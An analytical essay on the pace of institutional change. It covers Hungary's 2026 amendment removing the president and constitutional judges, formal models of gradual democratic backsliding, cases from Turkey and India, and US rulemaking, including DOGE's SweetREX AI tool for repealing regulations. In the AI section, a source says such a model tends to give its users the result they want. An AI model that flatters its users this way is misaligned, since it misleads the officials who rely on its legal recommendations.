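Péter Magyar's Tisza party won Hungary's election on 12 April 2026 and ended Orbán's 16 years in power. The party has 141 of the 199 seats in parliament, eight more than it needs to amend the constitution without other parties' votes.

Magyar called on the heads of the main state institutions to resign by the end of May. President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz's deputies had elected in 2024, stayed in office and on 29 May asked the Venice Commission for its opinion, according to Infostart's *Vizsgálódik Magyarországon a Velencei Bizottság* (2026). He also asked the Constitutional Court to review any law aimed at removing him. Adevărul's *Parlamentul ungar votează demiterea președintelui numit în timpul guvernării Viktor Orbán* reports that seven judges withdrew because the case concerned them personally, and that the court could not hear it.

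On 22 June, Hungary's government published the text of a constitutional amendment that would end President Tamás Sulyok's term (Serdült, 2026, *Itt az alaptörvény-módosítás, mellyel Sulyok Tamást eltávolítaná a kormány*). Parliament passed it by 139 votes to six on 13 July, while Fidesz and its ally boycotted the vote. Sulyok signed it on 18 July, saying he had no legal choice, according to Večernji list's *Mađarski predsjednik potpisao zakon koji završava njegov mandat*. He left office the next day, 27 days after the text appeared and 98 days after the election. His five-year term would have lasted until March 2029.

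The same amendment restored a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which removed four of them, including Polt. A fifth judge, Csaba Hende, lost his seat because he had spent 12 years as a member of parliament, according to the Fidesz politician Balázs Hidvéghi in Infostart's *Hidvéghi Balázs* (2026). The heads of the supreme court and the national judicial office face a slower removal process, which the amendment lets judges start. The amendment also cut the number of laws that need a two-thirds majority and abolished the Fiscal Council's veto, as Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării* describes.

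Five new judges leave Tisza three short of a majority on the 15-member court. Hungarian constitutional judges serve 12-year terms. If those terms were evenly spread, Tisza would have waited 6.4 years for a majority without the amendment, and it would now wait another 2.4 years. In the meantime, the remaining judges can strike down ordinary laws. But they can review constitutional amendments only for procedural faults, so Tisza can prevent them from striking down a measure over its content by writing it into the constitution.

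Poland's coalition needed almost three years to gain disputed control of one court, and it still faces a president who can veto its laws. Tisza removed a president and a third of the constitutional court in just over three months. Although Hungary's judges serve longer terms than Poland's, Tisza moved faster because it could change the rules that set term dates.

The size of each government's majority determined which officials it could remove, but not which officials could obstruct it. Drinóczi notes that Hungary's president can delay a law or refer it to the Constitutional Court but can't finally block it, so Sulyok's term barely constrained the government. Nawrocki's term does constrain the Polish coalition, which can't shorten it.

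But even a short delay could have been expensive that summer. Up to 17 billion euros of EU money, about 8 percent of Hungary's GDP, depended on 27 reforms due in August, according to the New Zealand Initiative's *Using Orbán tactics to purge opponents is wrong way*. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, also stresses that part of the money was about to expire. President Sulyok could hold up laws for a few weeks, which gave him some power to make Hungary miss the deadline, though it is unclear whether he would have used it.

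### Why restorers wait longer than their predecessors

Governments that restore democratic institutions are an imperfect guide to how much calendars delay an incumbent who is eroding democracy, because they usually obey the law. A government that promised to bring back the rule of law loses support, and sometimes EU money, if it is caught ignoring a court. In Poland, Tusk's coalition mostly let the terms of the old Constitutional Tribunal judges run out. Law and Justice had earlier gained a usable majority on the Tribunal in about two years, under the same nine-year terms. The Polish delays since 2023 are therefore closer to an upper limit on how long those terms would hold up an incumbent who is willing to break rules.

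Respect for law explains only part of the difference between the two governments. Law and Justice also had an ally as president, while the coalition had an opponent. If Nawrocki had lost the 2025 election, the coalition could probably have seated a majority by late 2026 without breaking or stretching any rule.

Hungary's restorers followed the procedure for amending the constitution, but they did not keep to the terms of office they had inherited. Their amendment also went beyond undoing Fidesz's appointments by barring anyone who has served 12 years in parliament, or won a seat in three elections, from running again. The limit counts past service, and Tisza first entered parliament in 2026, so for now it affects Tisza's opponents. Hidvéghi calls it a retroactive ban on many of them. This is the hardest part of the amendment to defend as restoring democracy, because it restricts whom voters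 may choose and does not free any institution from Fidesz's control.

### Whether a government may break terms to restore the rule of law

The Venice Commission generally holds that measures to restore the rule of law should themselves respect it. Nussberger explains that the Commission allows exceptions when obeying existing legislation "would perpetuate an unacceptable status quo". It considers whether a measure is proportionate and whether a milder one would work, and it accepts that a pressing need can exceptionally justify removing judges. But Nussberger warned in June 2026, before the Hungarian vote, that ending constitutional judges' terms early could make their tenure look dependent on politics and damage the court's credibility.

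Wojciech Sadurski, her colleague on the Commission, puts more weight on the exception. In *What the Oath-Taking Opinion Really Means* (2026), he objects to strict compliance with rules that a defeated government wrote to keep its power. He calls the result a "Sisyphean democracy", in which voters change the government but the old government's appointees keep undoing the new one's work. He thinks Poland since 2023 is the clearest case.

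The Polish opinion that Sadurski welcomes supports less than his argument might suggest. The six seats were already empty, and the Commission found that the president had no right to choose among the people elected to fill them. Letting those judges take an oath without him ends the obstruction without cutting anyone's term short. Sulyok and the five Hungarian judges still had time left in their terms, so removing them needs a stronger justification.

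Drinóczi tried to supply one in May 2026. She argues that EU law limits how far a state can invoke its own constitutional identity, that reforms should be judged against the erosion that came before them, and that the EU's founding values are legally enforceable. On these grounds she finds it easier to justify removing constitutional judges, who can annul laws and whose rulings helped Fidesz, than removing President Sulyok, who had few powers and played little part in the erosion. She also wants each judge's record assessed individually. Contrary to both points, the amendment removed Sulyok outright and chose four of the five judges by age.

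Human rights groups that had long criticised Orbán also objected to the method. Amnesty International said Sulyok was entitled to a fair procedure, and Human Rights Watch said the amendment was reminiscent of the Fidesz era. Sulyok could have been impeached, but only for unconstitutional conduct, and his critics mostly accused him of passivity and partisanship. Baka, who was himself removed under Fidesz, supported removing Sulyok if it led to a new constitutional order.

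*How to Set Aside Hungarian Cardinal Laws* (von Bogdandy and Spieker, 2022) considered a government without the two-thirds majority needed to amend cardinal laws. It proposed that such a government set aside cardinal laws that violate EU values, and argued that EU law would even require it to. Tisza's two-thirds majority made that unnecessary in 2026, but a future government with 55 percent of the seats would still face the question. *The removal of high public office holders* (Hungarian Helsinki Committee, 2026) found no fully developed international or EU criteria for removing such officials, and only Poland as a similar case within the EU.

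The Venice Commission plans to discuss Hungary on 11 and 12 December 2026 (Sereg, 2026, *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*). Its opinion won't be binding and will come almost five months after Sulyok left. Waiting for it would have delayed Magyar by those months and taken him past the August deadline for EU money. Acting without it set a precedent that any later Hungarian government with two-thirds of the seats can use to end officials' terms in the same way. Fidesz won such a majority in 2010 with 53 percent of the vote.

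## Leaders who choose to go slowly

Governments that restore democratic institutions usually have reason to hurry, but a leader who is eroding them may prefer to go slowly, because people who would protest the takeover of a court might ignore a change in how it assigns cases. Some of the delay would then remain even if every hostile judge resigned and every bill were already drafted.

### Why small steps might meet less resistance

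In *The Anatomy of Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman draw on a survey of 16 countries where elected leaders weakened democracy. They argue that such leaders take "small bites, each one providing the basis for the next." Rights depend on independent courts, courts depend on fair elections, and fair elections depend on people being free to speak and organise. Damage to one therefore weakens the others.

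Small steps also confuse people. Haggard and Kaufman ask whether Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was already an autocrat when his first term ended in 2007, or his second in 2011, or only when he became president in 2014. Opponents who can't agree on when he became one find it hard to rally, and foreign governments don't know when to speak out. Somer and McCoy add that defenders of democracy can recognise violent takeovers and totalitarian ideologies, but have more trouble recognising threats that look legal.

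The opposition's own ambitions make this worse. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of formal models of erosion, describes one by the political scientist Michael Miller in which the opposition takes office if citizens rise up against the incumbent. The opposition therefore has a reason to raise the alarm even when the incumbent has done nothing wrong, and citizens who know this may ignore a true warning.

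Haggard and Kaufman's survey of 16 countries can't show that going slowly works better than going fast. They define backsliding as incremental, so the survey includes no sudden takeovers for comparison.

### When splitting a step pays

Suppose an incumbent wants to move a country 0.6 of the way from full democracy to full control, and a step of size x provokes successful resistance with probability x². A single step of 0.6 fails with probability 0.36. A step of 0.2 fails with probability 0.04, so the probability that at least one of three such steps fails is 1 − 0.96³, or about 0.115. With six steps of 0.1, it falls to about 0.059.

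The result depends on resistance rising with the square of the step's size, so that one large step provokes much more resistance than several small ones. If resistance were proportional to the size of the step, with probability 0.6x, one step would still fail with probability 0.36 and three would fail with probability 0.32, so splitting the change would help little.

The advantage of going slowly also depends on people forgetting the earlier steps. If each country has a fixed limit and resists once the total change passes it, three steps carry the same risk as one, because both end at 0.6. If people instead react afresh to the running total at each step, the incumbent faces risks of 0.04, 0.16 and 0.36, and would have done better to move at once and face only the last.

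| How people respond | Risk with one step | Risk with three steps |
|---|---|---|
| To each step separately | 0.36 | 0.115 |
| Once the total passes a fixed limit | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| To the running total, afresh each time | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| To the running total, but half as strongly after each completed step | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| To each step separately, with a 15 percent yearly risk of losing office | 0.36 | 0.36 |

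The fourth row represents Haggard and Kaufman's point that each step makes the next one easier. If taking over public television halves the chance that later resistance succeeds, and taking over the courts halves it again, a leader gains by going slowly even when citizens remember every earlier step.

In the last row, each extra step takes a year, and the incumbent may lose office in that time for unrelated reasons, such as a recession. At a yearly risk of 15 percent, two extra years cancel the benefit of smaller steps. Going slowly makes sense for an incumbent who expects to govern for a decade, but not for one who may lose the next election.

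### What the leader knows and what the voters know

The example assumes the public's reaction. Formal models derive it from what voters know and want, and they give quite different reasons for leaders to go slowly.

In *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg (2025) model a government whose intentions are unclear to voters. As Grillo, Luo and colleagues present the model, the incumbent is either an ideologue, who wants new powers only to change policy, or a closet autocrat, who also wants them for their own sake. He knows which he is, but voters know only the probability *a* that he is an autocrat. He first proposes a reform, whose size *r* determines how far he can then move policy. Voters see the reform and decide whether to keep him.

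Let b be the policy change voters want, where zero means no change. Both types use the whole of their new power, so keeping the incumbent gives voters an expected payoff of −(r − b)² − ar², in which the last term is the harm an autocrat would do. Replacing him leaves policy at zero and gives them −b². Voters therefore keep him as long as

r ≤ 2b/(1 + a).

If b is 0.3 and voters think their leader is as likely as not to be an autocrat, they accept reforms up to 0.4. If they put the chance at one in ten, they accept reforms up to about 0.55. An established democracy, where few people suspect their leaders, is therefore more exposed than one where voters are wary. In one type of equilibrium, both kinds of leader propose the largest reform voters will accept, so voters learn nothing from it about the leader's intentions. Leaders hold back in this way only while voters can still remove them, so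 the model suggests a burst of measures after re-election, even where no rule ties the measures to that date.

*Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, by Grillo and Prato, models an incumbent who first decides whether to openly challenge a democratic norm. Voters then form an expectation of how far he will go, before he either escalates fully or partly retreats. They don't know how extreme he is, and they judge him both by the outcome and by how it compares with what they expected.

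A hypothetical voter with no stake in the policy loses 1 if the leader escalates fully and 0.2 if he partly retreats. After he challenges a democratic norm, she thinks the two outcomes equally likely, so she expects to lose 0.6. If he retreats, she loses 0.2 but feels relief worth 0.4, so she views him 0.2 more favourably than if he had never challenged the norm. If he escalates, she loses 1 and also feels disappointment worth 0.4. A leader who cares about popularity may therefore threaten a court and back down halfway, even if he and most voters value democracy.

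Grillo and Prato illustrate this with Matteo Salvini, then Italy's deputy prime minister. In 2018 he clashed with President Sergio Mattarella, who had refused to appoint a critic of the euro as finance minister. Salvini's side accepted a less controversial minister, and his approval rose by nine points during the clash. His hard line on immigration was also popular, so relief may explain little of the rise. Grillo and Prato's model differs from one in which a leader makes small challenges to test how strongly the public objects. They point out that such testing should become rare once politicians can learn voters' attitudes from social media and large datasets, while the relief mechanism would remain.

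In Luo and Przeworski's model in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, erosion is gradual even though the incumbent doesn't hold back. In each period he decides whether to tilt the next election further in his favour. Chance determines how much advantage an attempt brings, and the advantage accumulates. Voters see what he is doing, but if the challenger is worse on policy, they must choose between a better policy now and the ability to replace the government later. They may knowingly keep a popular incumbent who tilts elections. An unpopular incumbent cheats because he has no other hope of staying in office.

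The incumbent in Luo and Przeworski's model "takes every opportunity", yet democracy still declines gradually. A slow decline in a country's democracy score is therefore not evidence that its leader preferred to go slowly.

### Do voters punish a severe opening move?

Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, tested whether the order of a leader's undemocratic actions affects voters' willingness to remove him, in an experiment with 4,234 American adults. Each read about a hypothetical governor who shared their party and their views on four policies. The governor took six actions three months apart, and after each one respondents said whether they would vote to remove him in a recall election. An earlier survey had ranked six undemocratic actions by perceived harm. The least harmful was barring election officials from taking outside donations, and the most harmful was abolishing the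 bipartisan election commission. Some respondents saw these actions in rising order of severity, some in falling order and some in a mixed order. A comparison group saw six controversial but democratic actions, such as vetoing a bill.

When the governor began with the most severe action, 52 percent of respondents voted immediately to remove him, compared with 30 percent when he began with the mildest. After two actions, 68 percent and 46 percent, respectively, had voted to remove him at least once. Over the whole experiment, respondents who saw the actions ordered from most to least severe were 32 percent more likely to turn against him in any given period than those who saw the reverse order. A mixed order worked about as well for him as starting mild and escalating steadily, so he benefited from avoiding a severe start, with no detectable further benefit from careful escalation.

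This supports the idea that leaders choose to go slowly, but the governor lost nearly as much support after two mild actions as after one severe action, even though everyone in the experiment had reason to like him. By the end, only 18 or 19 percent of participants had never voted to remove him, whatever the order of the actions, compared with 40 percent in the comparison group. Yeung suggests that some people may judge the total of a leader's actions, which would remove most of the benefit of splitting one step into several. The similar final results can't confirm this, because by then everyone had seen the same worst action and may have reacted to that alone.

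The experiment also held the recall fixed, so nothing the governor did early on made him harder to remove later. A real leader could use the delay to rig the vote before people turned against him. The experiment also tests Grillo and Prato's idea only loosely, because the governor never retreated from any of his actions.

An election in Turkey shows how a blatant step can hurt a governing party at the polls. The opposition won the Istanbul mayoralty in March 2019 by about 13,000 votes. The electoral authorities annulled the result at the governing party's request, and the same opposition candidate won the June rerun by about 800,000. Grillo, Luo and colleagues describe a study by the political scientist Milan Svolik, who found that changes in who turned out mattered more to the swing than voters switching sides.

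### Turkey from 2002 to 2017

Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party (AKP) won 363 of the 550 seats in Turkey's parliament in November 2002. It didn't enlarge the Constitutional Court until 2010 or introduce a presidential system until 2017.

A fixed date explains part of the first pause. President Ahmet Necdet Sezer, a former head of the Constitutional Court, had a seven-year term that ran to May 2007. He appointed the court's judges, mostly from lists that other courts drew up, and he refused to sign many of the government's appointments of senior officials. If he sent a constitutional amendment back, parliament needed 367 votes to pass it again, and the AKP had won 363 seats.

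The European Union gave the AKP another reason to wait. In December 2002, EU leaders promised to decide two years later whether Turkey was democratic enough to start membership talks, and the talks opened in October 2005. Meanwhile, the AKP abolished the state security courts and reduced the army's political role. It didn't need these reforms if it was only waiting for Sezer to leave, although weakening the army also protected the party, since the generals had forced an earlier Islamist-led government from power in 1997. The EU froze part of the talks in December 2006, five months before Sezer's term was due to end. Both restraints weakened at nearly the same time, so their timing doesn't indicate which had mattered more.

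The AKP's next pause looks more like a choice, because neither a hostile president's term nor unfinished drafting can explain it. In August 2007 parliament elected the AKP's Abdullah Gül as president. The party held 341 seats, more than the 330 it needed to put an amendment to a referendum. A committee under the law professor Ergun Özbudun had drafted a whole new constitution that year, but the AKP shelved it.

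In February 2008 the party tried a narrower change, amending the constitution to let women wear headscarves at universities. A prosecutor asked the Constitutional Court to ban the AKP. The court annulled the amendment in June, and in July six of its 11 judges voted for the ban, one short of the number required. The party waited until March 2010 to propose enlarging the court to 17 seats, and it packaged the proposal with popular reforms, including an end to legal immunity for the leaders of the 1980 coup. The opposition was divided in the way Haggard and Kaufman describe. Some liberals who distrusted Erdoğan supported the package because it weakened the army and the old judges, and 58 percent of voters approved it that September.

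About 31 months passed between Gül's election and the court proposal. The party had the votes and a friendly president, so caution is the most likely explanation for the delay, especially after the court nearly banned the party. But the judges it feared could stay until they turned 65, so their tenure was part of the reason it was cautious.

The AKP won 327 seats in 2011, three too few to call a referendum on its own, and 317 in November 2015. A nationalist party supplied the missing votes for the presidential system only after the failed coup of July 2016. The day after the coup attempt, the authorities suspended more than 2,700 judges and prosecutors. Nobody could have compiled such a list overnight, and the government said it had long been investigating followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, whom it blamed for the coup. The names were apparently ready beforehand, and the wait ended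 because of an emergency rather than a scheduled date.

A model that Grillo, Luo and colleagues attribute to Howell, Shepsle and Wolton helps explain why emergencies matter. In the model, a legislature or court may let an executive acquire new powers in case it wants him to use them in a crisis. Each new power becomes the starting point for the next request, so he can go further each time.

This assumes that Erdoğan already had a plan and held it back. He may instead have come to want more power only after the headscarf dispute, the street protests of 2013 or the coup attempt. The record would look much the same whether he changed his mind or had hidden his aims.

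### India since 2014

Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) won 282 of the 543 elected seats in India's lower house in May 2014. It moved quickly against the judges' control of judicial appointments. In August, with support from opposition parties, both houses passed a constitutional amendment that gave the government a say in choosing senior judges. The amendment took effect in April 2015 after enough states ratified it, but the Supreme Court struck it down that October.

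To pass other laws, the BJP had to deal with the upper house, the Rajya Sabha, where it held fewer than 50 of about 245 seats. State legislators elect most members for six years, and a third leave every two years. A party that starts with a fifth of the seats and wins 60 percent of the seats that open in each round will hold a third of the house after one round, 47 percent after two and a majority after three. Three rounds take four to six years, depending on when the first one falls.

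The upper house delayed India's citizenship bill, which gave non-Muslim migrants from three neighbouring countries an easier route to citizenship. The government introduced the bill in 2016, and the lower house passed it in January 2019, but it lapsed without a vote in the upper house. The government reintroduced it after winning re-election, and both houses passed it within days in December 2019.

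But the government could get around the upper house by using money bills, which the upper house can delay for only 14 days and can't block. In 2017 the government used one to reorganise tribunals and create electoral bonds, which let donors fund parties anonymously. The Supreme Court struck down the bonds in February 2024, after parties had used them to raise money for one general election, in 2019. From its first day, the government could also open tax investigations or cancel charities' licences to receive foreign money without going through parliament, so the legislative calendar doesn't explain when it used these powers.

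The clearest sign that the BJP chose its pace is its handling of Kashmir's autonomy. The party had promised for decades to end it, yet governed the state from 2015 in a coalition whose agreement left the autonomy in place. The BJP left the coalition in June 2018, and the state legislature was dissolved in November. Modi's government then waited until after the general election and revoked the autonomy on 5 August 2019, 67 days into his second term. The BJP still had no majority of its own in the upper house, but several opposition parties voted with it, so a sudden step can also divide the opposition, as a gradual one can.

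India had nothing like the EU's membership talks to reward restraint, but its history gave leaders a reason to be cautious. Indira Gandhi declared an emergency overnight in June 1975, jailed her opponents and lost the election she called for March 1977. A later leader might reasonably conclude that it is safer to move less openly. Caution explains only part of the record since 2014, though, because the government has moved fast where it had the votes and delayed where it didn't.

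### How to separate choice from the calendar

Bukele's allies replaced a court on the day their legislature first met, Fidesz removed a constitutional obstacle within months, and Trump signed most of his first year's orders early in that year. If small steps are safer, these leaders seem to have chosen the riskier course.

The situations of Bukele, Fidesz and Trump can explain why they moved quickly. Bukele was so popular that he had little reason to fear resistance. Fidesz held a two-thirds majority that it might not win again, and Trump had less than two years before midterm elections, which usually go against the president's party. In the worked example, low resistance and a high risk of losing office both favour one large step. But if fear of resistance explains slow leaders, and a lack of fear or time explains fast ones, the theory can fit any speed after the fact. To test it, researchers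 would have to estimate a leader's popularity and likely time in office before he acts, then predict his pace.

The most useful evidence comes from periods after a fixed date has passed, when no rule prevents leaders from acting. In Turkey, that period began on 28 August 2007, when Gül took office. The AKP had a draft constitution ready, so if the calendar had been the only restraint, it should have moved against the court within weeks. The party put off that confrontation but filled a vacancy elsewhere quickly. Gül named a new head of the Higher Education Board in December, the same month the previous head's term ended.

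The event that ends a pause also helps explain it. A leader who resumes after a landslide, a split in the opposition or a coup attempt, rather than when a vacancy opens or new staff arrive, was probably waiting for resistance to weaken. Elections are harder to interpret because they change both the number of seats and how safe the leader feels. The Kashmir decision helps separate these two effects because the government's position in the upper house had barely changed.

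Some delays result from both the calendar and the leader's own choice. A leader with enough votes to enlarge a court may prefer to fill its seats as they open, because replacing a retired judge is unlikely to provoke protest. The calendar does slow him down, since an earlier vacancy would have let him act sooner, but only because he thinks avoiding the wait is not worth the trouble that enlarging the court would cause.

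## The work that erosion takes

Even an incumbent who has the votes, doesn't have to wait for a fixed date and fears no protest needs people to draft laws and orders, search existing law for openings, vet and place loyal staff, prosecute opponents, watch critics and defend against lawsuits. This work lengthens the process only if it can't be finished while the incumbent is waiting for something else.

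### Which work causes delay

Drafting laws seldom seems to delay a government with a majority. Fidesz wrote and passed a constitution in under a year, and Erdoğan's and Bukele's parties each had a constitutional draft that they left unused. Reviewing regulations takes more work because there are so many. In February 2025 Trump told agencies to review their rules and gave them 60 days to list the ones to repeal. Many departments missed the deadline, according to *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a set of slides and instructions that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) prepared for the federal housing department (HUD). No fixed date delayed them, so workload is the most likely reason, although the slides were promoting a tool that would do the job faster.

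Finding people to appoint probably takes longer than drafting. A new US president fills about 4,000 political posts, and about 1,300 need the Senate's consent, which faster vetting can't speed up. But a shortage of candidates delays an incumbent only where he needs the post filled. Dismissing an inspector general, for example, weakens oversight the same day, even if no one has picked a successor.

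Prosecutions can depend on finding someone willing to bring them. In September 2025 the chief federal prosecutor in eastern Virginia resigned under pressure to charge James Comey, the former FBI director. His replacement, Lindsey Halligan, had no experience as a prosecutor. She started on 22 September and obtained an indictment three days later, five days before the legal time limit for the charges ran out. The approaching deadline made the government move faster. In November a judge dismissed the case because Halligan's appointment was unlawful.

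A government mostly defends lawsuits after it has acted. By July 2025, 69 of the roughly 110 lawyers in the Justice Department branch that defends federal policies had left or said they would. Trump kept signing orders, and the shortage was more likely to hurt him later, through missed filing dates and weaker arguments. A government can also monitor critics while it does other things, so the labour this takes limits how many people it can watch more than how soon it can act.

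### Work done before taking office

A candidate can do much of this work before winning, so that it doesn't use up time in office. The best-documented American example is Project 2025, which the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, began in 2022 to prepare for the next Republican president. It published about 900 pages of proposals, built a database of possible appointees and ran training courses for them. In the summer of 2024, undercover reporters recorded Russell Vought, who had written one of the chapters, saying that his own organisation was drafting hundreds of orders, regulations and memos for a second Trump term.

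Trump disowned Project 2025 during the campaign, then put Vought in charge of the White House budget office. Time magazine found that nearly two-thirds of the executive actions in his first days back in office fully or partly matched the project's proposals. Many of those proposals repeated ideas from Trump's first term, so a match doesn't prove that anyone used the drafts. But he could hardly have signed well over a hundred executive orders in his first hundred days if his staff had started writing them in January 2025.

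The personnel work is harder to assess. The organisers hoped to collect 20,000 names, but it's unclear how many appointees came from the database.

The Project 2025 preparation also allowed for more waiting than the administration later accepted. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* notes that the project didn't specifically advocate skipping public comment on regulations, and that several of its proposals invited comment.

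### One regulation, day by day

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and then publishes a final rule. The final rule must respond to significant comments (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration*, 2026). Repealing a rule ordinarily takes the same steps.

Trump's rule on the civil service went through the full rulemaking procedure. It created Schedule Policy/Career, a category for employees who influence policy, and agencies can dismiss the people in it at will. In *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2025), the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) argued that the jobs would stay nonpartisan and that agencies could quickly remove people who performed badly or deliberately subverted presidential directives. The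 Economic Policy Institute's *OPM finalizes regulation enabling firing federal employees for political reasons* describes the rule as a way to carry out political firings and puts the number of employees affected at about 50,000, or 2 percent of the federal workforce.

Much of the drafting was years old. Trump first issued the underlying order in October 2020, Joe Biden revoked it, and Trump reinstated it with amendments on the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career*. But in 2024 Biden's officials had also adopted a regulation protecting these employees, and Trump's OPM chose to replace it with a new one.

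| Stage | Dates | Days | Mostly work or waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to proposed rule | 20 January to 23 April 2025 | 93 | Work |
| Comment period | 23 April to 7 June 2025 | 45 | Waiting |
| End of comments to final rule | 7 June 2025 to 6 February 2026 | 244 | Work |
| Publication to effect | 6 February to 9 March 2026 | 31 | Waiting |
| Total | | 413 | |

The comment period and the wait before the rule took effect add up to 76 days, or 18 percent of the total. The Act requires an opportunity to comment but sets no minimum number of days, so OPM chose the length of the comment period, first allowing 30 days and then adding 15. The wait before a rule takes effect is at least 30 days by law.

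The longest stage lasted 244 days and began when the comment period closed. OPM had received 40,500 comments, and Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026) reports that about 94 percent opposed the rule. At five minutes per comment, reading them all would take 3,375 hours, or 17 weeks for a team of five. That is about half of the stage, but the reading could have gone faster, because many comments on such rules are copies of a form letter and OPM could have assigned more readers. OPM also had to finish the final text, which ran to more than 250 pages. Because a 43-day government shutdown and a White House review fell in the same stage, some of the days may have been idle, and 244 days is an upper limit on the work.

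None of the 413 days was due to litigation. A coalition of unions and a group representing public employees updated their lawsuit on 4 March 2026, and the rule took effect five days later.

OPM still couldn't move anyone into the new category, because that required a further executive order naming the positions. OPM's *Schedule Policy/Career* lists a memorandum on that order dated 8 June 2026, 91 days after the rule took effect. Agencies had until 8 April to write their internal policies, which explains at most 30 of those days. The process took more than 16 months from the first order to the June memorandum, even though the core of the policy had existed since 2020. Meanwhile, more than 300,000 federal employees had left by other routes. The procedure delayed one new power over a small share of the workforce but did not stop the wider cuts.

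### How "good cause" removes the wait

The Act lets an agency skip public comment if it finds, for good cause, that the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest." With good cause, it can also skip the 30-day wait before the rule takes effect. If OPM had used the exception successfully, it would have avoided the 76 days of waiting and much of the work that followed, because it would have had no comments to answer before publishing.

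Agencies used the good cause exception long before Trump's second term. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that agencies cited good cause for about 71 percent of the major interim final rules it reviewed from January 2013 to January 2025. Interim final rules take effect before the public can comment, so this figure doesn't measure how often agencies skipped advance comment overall.

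Minovi (2025), in *Access Denied*, counted roughly 600 final rules from six science agencies in the first six months of the current term and found that 182 had skipped notice and comment. Her organisation, the Union of Concerned Scientists, opposes these policies, and the 30 percent share means little without the same count for earlier presidents. The administration's instructions are clearer evidence of a change. In October 2025 the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies to use the good cause exception to notice and comment when they repealed rules they considered "facially unlawful." It also cut its own maximum review time from 120 days to 14 for such repeals, and to 28 days for other well-documented deregulation, according to Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues (2026), in *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*. These reductions,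 of up to 106 days, required no new technology.

The administration used other exceptions. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that border and immigration rules concerned foreign affairs, which the Act exempts from public comment. The health department dropped a long-standing policy of taking comments on rules about grants and benefits, which the Act also exempts.

A court can reject an agency's claim of good cause and strike down the rule, but this is less likely if the agency takes comments after publication and then issues a new final rule (Coghlan 2025, *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*). The public still gets to comment, but the first rule is already in force during the comment period.

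A direct final rule is a different shortcut, meant for changes that nobody is likely to oppose. The Energy Department used one to try to make its regulations expire automatically, but withdrew it after receiving critical comments (law firm Foley, *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating*, 2026). The withdrawal may have delayed the department only a little, because it had an ordinary proposed rule pending on the same subject, with comments already in, and could continue with that rule.

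Cheap drafting makes this double approach easier. DOGE's instructions to HUD say the AI tool would produce a proposed rule and a direct final rule together, because the extra effort was minimal. (They also advised staff to choose the ordinary procedure for controversial repeals.)

### AI in federal rulemaking

DOGE's SweetREX tool was supposed to do most of the work of repealing rules. It compared each section of a department's regulations with the underlying statutes and recommended whether to keep or delete that section. It then drafted the legal documents, grouped the public's comments by argument and wrote the final rule. Staff could overrule it at each step, but the instructions made deletion the default.

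The first task is to search for legal openings, but the criteria went beyond law. They included whether Congress had authorised the rule, and also whether it hindered innovation or burdened small businesses, which are political judgements. In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, a person familiar with the documents said that such a model tends to give its users the result they want.

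One slide estimates how many hours agency lawyers spend on each section of a regulation.

| Task | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the rulemaking documents | 10 | 0.5 |
| Analyse and answer more than 100,000 comments | 10 | 0.2 |
| Draft the final rule | 10 | 0.5 |
| Total | 30 | 1.2 |

The totals imply a saving of 96 percent, but the slide lists 93. The lower figure matches a different pair of numbers in FedScoop's account, a drop from 36 hours to 2.4, which covers policy staff as well as lawyers. All of these numbers were estimates in a sales presentation. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that the baseline for comments was "wildly incorrect," because even rushed rules often needed weeks of review. The AI column lists 12 minutes for the comments, or about a hundredth of a second each.

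The results fell far short of the plan. In July 2025, DOGE proposed using AI to eliminate half of about 200,000 federal regulations by January 2026. OIRA's *Regulatory Reform Report* lists 646 deregulatory actions for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, of which 218 changed the Code of Federal Regulations. One action can remove many rules, so these counts aren't directly comparable. But even if each of the 218 had removed a hundred rules, the total would have been under a quarter of the target, with three months left. Many of the repeals the administration claimed in 2025 only extended comment periods or postponed dates, according to *The week in regulations*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation.

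It's also unclear how much of that output came from AI. Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations* reports DOGE's claim that the tool had written "100% of deregulations" at the consumer finance regulator and made over 1,000 assessments at HUD. FedScoop's source couldn't tell from the documents whether HUD had used the tool to write or repeal any rule, and HUD's public list of AI uses doesn't include it.

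The Department of Transportation went further and said it would use AI to write new rules. In December 2025 more than a hundred employees watched a presenter use Google's Gemini to produce a proposed rule. He said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the writing, according to staff who spoke to ProPublica. The document apparently lacked the legally binding text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted drafts ready for White House review within 30 days of an idea, and said a first draft should take no more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," he told colleagues. When ProPublica reported this, the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule but hadn't published it.

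The department had also lost more than a hundred lawyers since Trump's return, so some of the hours AI saves there may only make up for their absence.

AI has a more established role in sorting comments. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* summarises reporting that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each commenter supports a rule, and the Transportation Department uses it to categorise comments. This could shorten the stage that took OPM 244 days. None of these agencies appears to have published how much time AI has saved.

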